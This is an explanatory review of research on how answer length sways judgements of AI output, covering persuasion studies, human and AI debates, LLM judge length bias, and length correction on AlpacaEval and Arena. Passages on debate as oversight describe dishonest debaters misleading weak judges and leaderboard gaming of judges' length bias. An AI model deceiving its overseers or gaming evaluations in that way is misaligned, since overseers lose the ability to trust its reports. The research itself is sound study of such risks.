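Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong. Whether this effect is length bias depends on what the longer explanations contained. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the experiment on length, 179 participants each rated answers to 40 questions. One group saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, another saw similar questions answered by Google's PaLM 2, and a third saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

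The researchers fixed each answer before generating different explanations for it, so all versions of an answer were equally correct. Every explanation stated low, medium or high confidence. Some contained only that statement, in about nine words, while others were short or long. The median length varied by model, from 24 to 34 words for short explanations and from 64 to 115 for long ones.

There was strong evidence that long explanations raised confidence more than short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and stronger evidence that short explanations raised it more than none (a Bayes factor above 100). Bayes factors don't measure the size of an effect. The results were about four times as likely if long explanations and bare statements of confidence were equally useful for telling right answers from wrong ones as they were if one was more useful than the other.

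The experiment held the correctness of the answer fixed, but not the content of the explanation. The researchers asked the model to use as few words as possible for the short explanations and gave no instruction about length for the long ones. In one example, a moving cart hits another and sticks to it, and the correct answer is that both then have the same velocity. The confident short explanation says that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false (momentum is). The long one correctly explains that the carts have the same velocity because they stuck together. Someone who knew physics would be right to prefer it, so some of readers' extra confidence in the long explanations may have been a response to better content.

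Most participants didn't know enough to judge the model's answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the questions themselves after reading the model's explanation, and they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. They resemble the students in the environment experiment who could recall little about the topic. Experts might make better use of a long explanation, because each extra step gives them another chance to spot a mistake.

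The experiment also made right and wrong answers unusually hard to tell apart. Each answer appeared with high, medium and low confidence about equally often, so readers couldn't use the wording to judge whether it was correct. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the model's own internal estimate, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An accurate sentence about uncertainty therefore helped them more than a longer explanation did, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate.

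The models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time because the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. With a model that is nearly always right, the extra confidence from a long explanation would more often be justified, but readers would still have trouble noticing its errors.

### Three versions of one argument

To separate the effect of length from that of information, an experiment needs at least three messages. Here is an invented 50-word argument about a town library:

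"The council should keep the library open on Sundays. Last year it had more visitors on Sundays than on any other day. A third came with children. Closing on Sundays would save £20,000 a year, less than the council spends on its Christmas lights."

This version makes the same claims in 150 words:

"Whether to keep the library open on Sundays is a serious question that deserves a careful answer rather than a quick one. My own view is that the council should keep it open, and I will explain why. The first thing to consider is how people actually use the building. Last year it had more visitors on Sundays than on any other day, so Sunday was the busiest day of the week. It is also worth thinking about who those visitors were. A third came with children, which is to say that one in every three had a child with them. Then there is the matter of money, which nobody should ignore. Closing the library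 on Sundays would save £20,000 a year. To put that figure in context, it is less than the council spends on its Christmas lights. Taking all of this into account, the saving isn't worth it."

This one also has 150 words, but uses the extra space for new evidence:

"The council should keep the library open on Sundays. Last year it had more visitors on Sundays than on any other day, and a third of those Sunday visitors came with children. In a survey, half of the Sunday visitors said they worked every weekday and couldn't come at another time. The library's free homework club also meets on Sundays. Sixty pupils attend it, and neither of the town's schools has room for it. When the next town closed its library on Sundays, total visits fell by a fifth, and few of the Sunday visitors moved to other days. That council reopened the library after ten months. Closing ours would save £20,000 a year,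 which is less than the council spends on its Christmas lights. The council could raise the same amount by renting the upper floor to the local adult college, which has already asked to use it."

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to read one of these or nothing, and half the readers read carefully and half skim. The table gives invented results, in points of added support relative to the group that read nothing.

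| Readers | Short | Padded | New evidence | Padded minus short | New evidence minus padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming | 3 | 6 | 6 | +3 | 0 |
| Careful | 5 | 4 | 10 | −1 | +6 |
| Everyone | 4 | 5 | 8 | +1 | +3 |

Comparing the padded version with the short one tests for length bias, because both make the same claims. Comparing the version with new evidence with the padded one measures the value of the evidence, because both have 150 words. The version with new evidence and the short version differ by 4 points, but that comparison alone doesn't show that 1 point came from length and 3 from information. Comparing a talkative AI with a terse person without length limits has the same problem.

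Padding added one point on average, but it added three among people who skimmed and subtracted one among people who read carefully. An audience with more skimmers would therefore show a larger length bias with the same messages. Because a bias measured in one group of readers may not apply to another, researchers should record how much readers know and care about the topic.

Wood and colleagues nearly compared the short and padded versions, though their long arguments added some detail. Steyvers and colleagues used long explanations that were closer to the version with new evidence, and compared them with shorter explanations rather than with padded ones of equal length. Their result therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of new evidence.

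Even the comparison at equal length doesn't prove that readers weighed the new evidence, because they may only have been impressed by the figures. To check, the researcher could add a fourth version with equally specific but irrelevant facts, such as the year the library opened and the number of books it holds. If that version persuaded people as well as the one with the survey and the homework club, they would be responding to the appearance of evidence. Counting claims alone, as in the studies of AI conversations, would not distinguish these two versions.

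## Debates before a judge

In a debate, unlike in the experiments on readers, an opponent can reply before the judge or audience decides. This makes extra length riskier, because the opponent can attack any weak argument it adds. But extra length can also leave the opponent with more to answer than the rules allow time for.

Suppose each side has four minutes, and making or answering an argument takes half a minute at normal speed. A speaker at normal speed makes eight arguments, and the opponent can answer them all. A speaker who talks twice as fast makes 16, so an opponent at normal speed has to leave eight unanswered. If the judge treats unanswered arguments as conceded, the fast speaker gains from those eight even if they are poor. If the judge ignores arguments delivered too fast to follow, the fast speaker gains nothing from the extra speed.

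### Equal time without equal words

Debating competitions usually limit speaking time. In American high-school policy debate, for example, a main speech generally lasts eight minutes and a rebuttal four or five. Equal time gives both sides the same number of words only if they speak at the same rate, as most people roughly do when talking at a normal pace.

A time limit doesn't restrict both sides equally when one is a person typing and the other is a language model. At the average rate of the elite debaters in the live persuasion study, a person could write about 136 words in four minutes. The AI systems in that study wrote twice as much in under a second, so a four-minute limit would hardly restrict them.

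Researchers can limit the number of words, but a person may then need all the allotted time to write what an AI writes immediately. They can also limit the number of rounds, but that doesn't restrict how much each side writes in a round.

Even when both sides get the same number of words and rounds, one may have more chances to reply. In a sequential debate with three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's arguments, while the first can answer only two of the second's. In a simultaneous debate, neither side sees the other's latest argument before writing its own, so each can answer two. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used both formats to have four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions before an LLM judge, with instructions to write about 200 words a turn. The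 sequential format significantly favoured the second speaker.

### Project Debater

IBM began work in 2012 on Project Debater, a system meant to debate a human champion aloud. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the format. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the topic. Each then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

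In February 2019, the system argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a former European champion. Before the debate, 79 percent of the audience favoured subsidies and 13 percent opposed them. The system could win over at most 21 percent of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87 percent, so the change in votes was an imperfect measure of skill. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the system had not won a debate when the paper came out.

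Because the system spoke through a synthetic voice, time limits constrained it much as they constrained Natarajan. It was very different from today's chatbots. It searched some 400 million newspaper articles for relevant sentences, added arguments that people had written or edited in advance, and arranged the results into speeches. To prepare a rebuttal, it listed claims the opponent might make, converted the opponent's speech to text and looked for matches. Across 78 topics, rebuttals made up only 11.3 percent of its words.

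Slonim and colleagues compared the system with people by giving crowd workers written opening speeches on the same 78 topics, without revealing who or what had produced them. Fifteen workers rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic method, including a version of GPT-2, an early language model. It scored significantly lower than expert human debaters, though not by much. The main text doesn't report how long the human speeches were, so it isn't clear whether the experts also said more.

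In a second test, which covered more of a debate, workers read an opening speech by the system, an opposing speech by a human expert and a second speech by the system. They rated whether the system had performed decently, and their average rating was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 topics. But the test compared the system only with simple automatic controls, not with a person arguing the same side. The expert had also recorded the opposing speech in reply to another person's opening, so it was not a rebuttal of the system's own arguments. The test therefore gives some evidence of how well the system could answer an opponent, but little evidence of how well its case would hold up against a rebuttal.

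Slonim and colleagues also provide some evidence on length. On another set of topics, they grouped the system's performances by the ratings that in-house staff gave them:

| Rating out of 5 | Topics | Average total words | Minutes at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.5 | 12 | 1,496 | 10.0 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 11 | 1,155 | 7.7 |
| Below 3 | 11 | 793 | 5.3 |

At an ordinary speaking rate, the best performances would have filled the ten minutes allowed and the worst only about half. This doesn't show that raters rewarded length, because the system left out material it was unsure about and so wrote least on topics where it had found little relevant evidence. The most serious errors, such as arguments that missed the point throughout a speech, also occurred only in the lowest group, so padding those speeches to ten minutes probably wouldn't have helped much.

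### GPT-4 against people in timed debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short typed debates with 900 Americans recruited through Prolific. Software matched each participant with either GPT-4 or another participant and randomly assigned the two to opposite sides of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

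Participants rated their own agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards the opponent's side. No outside judge chose a winner, so GPT-4 was trying to persuade the same person who was arguing against it.

With personal data, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than people without it. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 percent higher than in ordinary debates between people (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7). The better-known figure of 64.4 percent follows from these odds:

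1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

If participants who debated this version of GPT-4 were paired at random with participants who debated a person, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in 64.4 percent of pairs, excluding those in which both opponents were equally persuasive. Each pair compares two separate debates, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 won 64.4 percent of its debates.

Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent higher than people's, but the interval ran from 16.2 percent lower to 77.3 percent higher. By the same formula, GPT-4 would do better in about 55 percent of unequal pairs, with an interval from 46 to 64 percent, so it could have been slightly worse than people or considerably better.

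The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim because of a calculation error and changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. Personal data may still have helped, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

#### GPT-4 wrote less than people

Unusually, the people in this experiment wrote more than the AI. The prompts, published in the preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, at most six in a whole debate. Participants could write as much as time allowed. A higher word count therefore can't explain GPT-4's lead when it had personal data.

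This is good evidence that AI can sometimes out-persuade ordinary people without writing more than they do. It is less useful for estimating how much length matters, because Salvi and colleagues didn't vary the limit, and a limit on sentences is looser than one on words. They show the spread of word counts in a chart, but the main text doesn't give averages or results adjusted for length. They did adjust for whether participants thought they were debating an AI, and GPT-4 with personal data still had 70.2 percent higher odds of persuading them than people did.

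Adjusting for word count could increase GPT-4's lead if longer messages persuade better, or reduce it if GPT-4's shorter messages made its arguments easier to follow. As in the quiz study, nearly all the variation in length was probably between AI and people rather than within either group, so the adjustment would be imprecise.

GPT-4 also kept its advantage in speed. In a three-minute rebuttal, a person has to read the opponent's argument, think of an answer and type it. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the time limits may have made people less persuasive. Shortening the AI's messages in a timed debate therefore removes its advantage in volume but leaves people under time pressure that the AI doesn't face.

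The participants' own writing may also have affected their opinions. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved towards the side they had been told to defend. In the preprint, which covers 820 of the participants, the average shift towards the opponent was −0.22 points on the five-point scale in ordinary debates between people and +0.14 with the personalised GPT-4. The preprint suggests that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing out their case. If so, the effect of a debate may depend on how much both sides write, and capping only the AI's word count wouldn't control for how much the participant writes.

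The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and untrained opponents, so its results are weak evidence of how current models would fare against skilled debaters. The AI systems compared with elite debaters in 2026 were newer, but each side talked to participants separately, so neither had to answer an opponent and no judge compared their cases.

### Word limits when AI systems debate each other

Some researchers want to use debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. It relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

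These debates usually limit word count, because a time limit would do little to restrict two language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. Their prompt required debaters to keep each argument within a set number of words, leave out closing summaries, and support their points with new quotations from the story. An external checker would verify the quotations.

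The prompt had one section for thinking and another for the argument, and the word limit applied only to the argument. It therefore controlled how much the judge had to read, but not how much the model reasoned first. Words within such a limit can also differ in usefulness, because a judge who can't see the story has more reason to trust 20 words of verified quotation than 20 words of assertion.

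Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, limited debaters to 100 words in each of three turns, so a judge had at most about 600 words to read, 300 from each side. The researchers chose the limit to hold human judges' attention. They set it by instructing the models, which tend to follow such limits loosely, and they don't report the arguments' actual lengths in the main text. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so one side probably didn't write much more than the other on average.

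An equal word limit can still favour a dishonest debater. A false claim may take ten words to make and sixty to refute, because the honest debater has to explain what is wrong and supply the missing facts. At 100 words a turn, a debater who makes several such claims could leave the opponent without enough space to answer them all. A longer limit would allow a fuller reply but also leave room for more false claims.

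### Winning more often and judging more accurately

A debater's win rate can differ greatly from judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Suppose debaters A and B meet 100 times, and each defends the correct answer 50 times.

| How the judge decides | A's wins when A is right | A's wins when A is wrong | A's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
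| Favours A regardless of the truth | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 50% |
| Favours A mainly when A is right | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 70% |

A wins equally often in both rows, but the judge is more accurate in the second. In the first row, B wins only 15 of the 50 debates in which B is right, so the judge is correct 35 + 15 = 50 times, no better than chance. In the second, B wins 25 of those 50 debates, so the judge is correct 45 + 25 = 70 times.

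If A won in the first row by writing more, a word limit would lower A's win rate. The limit could also make the judge more accurate, or less accurate if the extra words contained evidence for the correct answer, so a study of length has to measure accuracy as well as wins.

Better-rated arguments don't always win debates. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models won more often when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand. But when another LLM judge compared arguments side by side, it preferred those that models had written against their own positions, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions were matters of opinion, so the study couldn't measure accuracy.

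#### Human and AI judges in the 2026 study

The 2026 study did have correct answers. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Judges chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. This table gives results for the human judges and for AI judges that the researchers hadn't told to hold any particular belief:

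| Judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

Human judges improved by 16 points, while the AI judges' results ranged from a small gain to a large loss. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could lower it. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 percent to about the level of guessing, even though both debaters had the same word limit. Equal word limits evidently don't prevent a persuasive case for the wrong answer from misleading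 a weak judge.

The human result is less secure than it looks from the p-value alone. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the 95 percent interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47 to 67 percent. The judges were clearly more accurate after the debate than before it, but they may have done no better than guessing. They had also started below 50 percent on a two-option question, so some of the gain may be a return towards chance.

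Other participants judged a consultancy, in which a single AI argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge could ask it questions. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while their confidence rose. The AI persuaded them without improving their judgement, much as Steyvers and colleagues found with long explanations.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. But the final accuracy of the two groups differed by only 9 points, and with about 92 and 80 judges, the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24. The debates may also have contained more text, since two AIs write twice as much as one at the same limit per turn. Some of the benefit of debate could therefore come from reading more facts rather than hearing an opponent's reply. A consultancy with 200 words a turn would help separate these effects.

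#### What is known about length and verdicts

None of these studies randomly varied the length limit to measure how argument length affects verdicts. Carro and colleagues used about 200 words a turn in 2025 and 100 in 2026, but they also changed the questions, the debaters and the judges. The earlier work they review includes short debates that didn't make judges more accurate and later debates that did when debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. That difference in access could explain the results even if length had no effect.

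None of these debate studies repeats the live persuasion experiment's cap on both length and speed. Salvi and colleagues kept GPT-4's responses short but didn't slow it down. Project Debater spoke under the same time limits as its opponents, but the ratings comparing it with people were based on written speeches with no live opponent.

A smaller part of the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is the closest match in length. After reading a debate, human judges discussed it with two AI models. Each participant had three turns of up to 50 words, close to the 51-word target for the capped AI. The two models argued for opposite answers, so the discussion couldn't show whether AI or people were more persuasive. The judges' accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent during the discussion, but the change was not significant.

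## Length correction in comparisons between language models

The best-known chatbot rankings correct for length by default, but studies of persuasion rarely do. The correction uses past votes to estimate how much an answer gains from being longer, then predicts how the votes would have gone if the answers had been equally long. The mediation analysis in the quiz study follows the same logic, but the rankings have far more data. One analysis used more than 127,000 votes from a French website.

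### From votes to rankings

The simplest score is a win rate against one fixed opponent. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from 2023, gives a model 805 instructions and pairs each answer with one from a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair by estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 for three answers give a win rate of 50 percent.

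Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, uses human voters and doesn't compare every model with the same opponent. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Many pairs of models are rarely compared, so the site fits a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each language model a strength, β, choosing the strengths that best predict all the votes. The probability that one model beats another depends on the difference between their strengths, through the same formula that reward models use for the scores of two answers.

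Rankings usually multiply the strengths by about 174, so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead then means winning about 64 percent of votes. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, uses this method instead of the running Elo ratings used in chess because Elo ratings can depend on the order of the comparisons.

Neither calculation accounts for why a voter chose an answer. If voters favour long answers regardless of content, a wordy model will get a higher win rate or a larger β, which will look like greater ability. LLM judges may favour length more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken dialogues, found a length bias of 17.3 percent among LLM judges and 12.9 percent among human judges, though both figures may partly reflect better content in the longer responses.

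### Padding experiments with recent judges

The padding test in *Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs of answers. The longer answers had about 2.8 times as many words as the shorter ones but added no facts. Three of the five judges favoured the longer answers. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without padding any answers, they took 2,391 existing pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that judges have become substantially less sensitive to verbosity,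 and that people checking a judge no longer need to prioritize it when they use a standard pairwise prompt.

Five judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Bias score on padded answers | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

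The disagreement can't be due to newer models, because these are the same five models. The padding experiment is small, and each score has a standard error of up to 0.14. The scores for Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, but Flash's is borderline, and the two negative scores could be due to chance.

The correlations are harder to interpret. They don't hold content fixed, so a judge that favors padding could still show no correlation if the longer answers in MT-Bench were slightly worse in other ways. They are also oddly small. Even with no underlying relationship, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in a sample of this size, and the largest of the 21 is half that. All the judges saw the same pairs, so a single coincidence in the sample could explain this. But judges usually prefer complete answers to truncated ones, which should by itself produce some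 positive correlation. The padding experiment is therefore better evidence about these five judges, despite its small size.

It doesn't cover the 2026 models, and the correlation is the only result for them in either study. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of several judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warn that their finding may not hold for other prompts or tasks.

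Reward models can be strongly biased toward either longer or shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* used school mathematics problems, which have known answers, and had a model rewrite solutions to be at least two to three times longer. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct solution 83.7 percent of the time when it was wordy and 49.5 percent when it was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the opposite bias, picking the correct solution 56.2 percent of the time when it was wordy and 81.2 percent when it was concise.

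The instructions for those rewrites asked for more explanation and extra context, so the longer solutions may also have been more informative. *CoLD* (2025), which corrects reward models for mathematical reasoning, points out that a perfect test is impossible because it would require removing all meaning from a reasoning step while keeping its surface length exactly the same. Padding experiments can only approximate this test.

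### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's creators originally did not correct for length because people in their data, like the automatic judge, tended to prefer longer answers. Once developers began competing on the leaderboard, they could exploit the judge in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

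They first fit a model that predicts the judge's preference between model m and baseline b on instruction x:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−t), turns any number t into a probability. The formula has three terms:

- θm − θb is the difference in general ability between the model and the baseline.
- In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the result for this model. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off, so each extra word adds less than the one before.
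- γx is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψm − ψb is how differently the two models respond to difficulty. Without this term, a model that writes more on questions it finds hard could make length look harmful.

Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate:

Corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models, then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50 percent against itself, and if one model scores 40 percent against another, the other scores 60. Most other corrections, such as dividing by length, lose these properties.

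In an example with invented numbers, a model has an ability term of −0.4, so it is weaker than the baseline. The standard deviation of the length differences is 200 words, and φ is 1.0.

| Instruction | Extra words | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | With length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.76 | +0.4 | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.96 | −0.4 | 54.1% | 31.0% |
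| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Average | 200 | | | 54.1% | 40.4% |

For the first instruction, the terms add up to −0.4 + 0.76 + 0.4 = 0.76, and logistic(0.76) is 68.2 percent. Without the length term, they add up to zero, which gives 50 percent. Over all three instructions, the model appears to beat the baseline but would lose to it at equal length. Doubling the extra words from 200 to 400 raises the length term only from 0.76 to 0.96.

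### How much the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking the same models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. This table gives some of the win rates, in percent, for the concise and the detailed answers, with the gap between them in points:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Raw gap | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected gap |
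|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |

A one-line instruction changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points and its length-corrected score by 10. Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity to the instruction by the spread of a model's scores relative to their size. Length correction reduced this sensitivity from 25 percent to 10 percent.

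The improvement is uneven. The gap in win rate between concise and detailed answers fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it rose from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raw win rates near zero have little room to differ, which makes the raw gaps look small, but instructing these models to be brief still lowered their corrected scores substantially. The correction may have been too weak for them, or their brief answers may really have been worse because they left out useful material.

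Length correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 on the benchmark's measure of length, rose 20 places. An open model called Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, whose answers averaged 2,521, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that some open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's ranking was not yet corrected for length, and its voters may favour long answers too. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the corrected ranking matches people's preferences more closely, but not that it measures quality free of any influence from length.

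### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction, called style control, in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that they extended the Bradley-Terry model with four differences between the two answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

P(A beats B) = logistic(β of A − β of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

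Each z is the difference between two answers in one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on votes. For length, z is first calculated as the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33. The method then rescales these values so that the effects of different features are comparable. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, but Arena estimates one for all models.

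Length mattered much more than the formatting features. Its published coefficient was 0.249, so a length difference of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. With that difference, the longer of two otherwise equal answers would get 56 percent of the votes, an advantage of about 43 points on the usual rating scale.

After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B moved up to third.

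The size of the effect depends on who votes and what they vote on. *RSI Arena* (2026) fitted the same kind of statistical model to two sets of its own votes and got length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394, though the first estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers chose between code completions, corrected for response delay as well as length, and the broad tiers of models hardly changed.

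#### How Arena applies it in 2026

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. The site has since changed which features it corrects for. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena added controls for emoji and emotional tone to an experimental version because newer models had become more expressive.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception in August 2025, when the site returned its web-search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently in search than in chat. A search answer may be longer because it cites more sources, which some readers want.

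In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from private chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression, which now estimates and removes several influences, including length. Arena's ranking software has been open source since February 2026.

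### When longer answers are better

Both methods treat the entire advantage associated with length as undeserved. Suppose that in the invented AlpacaEval example, half of the length effect comes from useful detail and half from padding. A fair correction would remove only half of the length term, giving an average win rate of 47.2 percent. The standard correction removes the whole term and gives 40.4 percent, so the model loses about seven points for including useful detail.

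Li and colleagues accept that length and real quality may go together. Their example is step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. *Play Favorites* (2025) found evidence of this in LLM judges' scores. The judges scored longer answers higher, but the link with length effectively disappeared when the regression also included human ratings of the same answers. The judges seem to have favored longer answers mainly because people also rated them higher. However, people can also be biased toward longer answers, so human ratings don't settle how much of the preference is deserved.

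In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent tested whether correction makes a human ranking a better guide to capability. They used votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government that also applies style control by default. They ranked 116 models in three ways: without correction, adjusted for formatting, and adjusted for formatting, length and features of language such as variety of vocabulary.

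The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses a lot of formatting, fell 48. The live leaderboard uses different data and a narrower correction. In July 2026, turning on its style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Adjusting the rankings didn't make them agree better with tests of capability. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the index was 0.717 without correction and 0.635 with the full adjustment. The fully adjusted rankings also agreed less well than the uncorrected ones with six of the seven benchmarks that had enough models to compare.

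This result is a reason not to treat a style-controlled ranking as a measure of substance, but it doesn't show that the uncorrected ranking is better. The samples are small, and every confidence interval for the change from the formatting adjustment includes zero. Capability tests also don't measure much of what makes an answer pleasant or useful to read. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

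The French votes also suggest that one length coefficient is too simple. Each standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6 percent higher odds of winning when answers were shorter than the median, but only 6.3 percent higher odds when they were longer. Arena's method partly allows for this by dividing by the total length. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) adjusted judges' scores with a plain linear correction, which doesn't allow for it because it treats the thousandth word as adding as much as the tenth.

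### Models whose answers never overlap in length

A regression needs some variation in length to tell ability from length. Suppose a model always writes 400 words more than the baseline, with the same standard deviation of 200 as before, so that tanh(d / s) is always 0.96. It wins 64 percent of comparisons on instructions of average difficulty, which corresponds to a total of 0.56 inside the logistic function. Two very different explanations fit this equally well:

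| Explanation | Ability | Length effect (φ) | Total | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but wordy | −0.40 | 1.0 | −0.40 + 0.96 = 0.56 | 40% |
| Strong, and length is irrelevant | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 64% |

More votes wouldn't help, because every vote has the same difference in length. AlpacaEval's method adds a small penalty for large values of φ, so with data like these its estimate would be biased towards the second explanation, whether or not that explanation was true.

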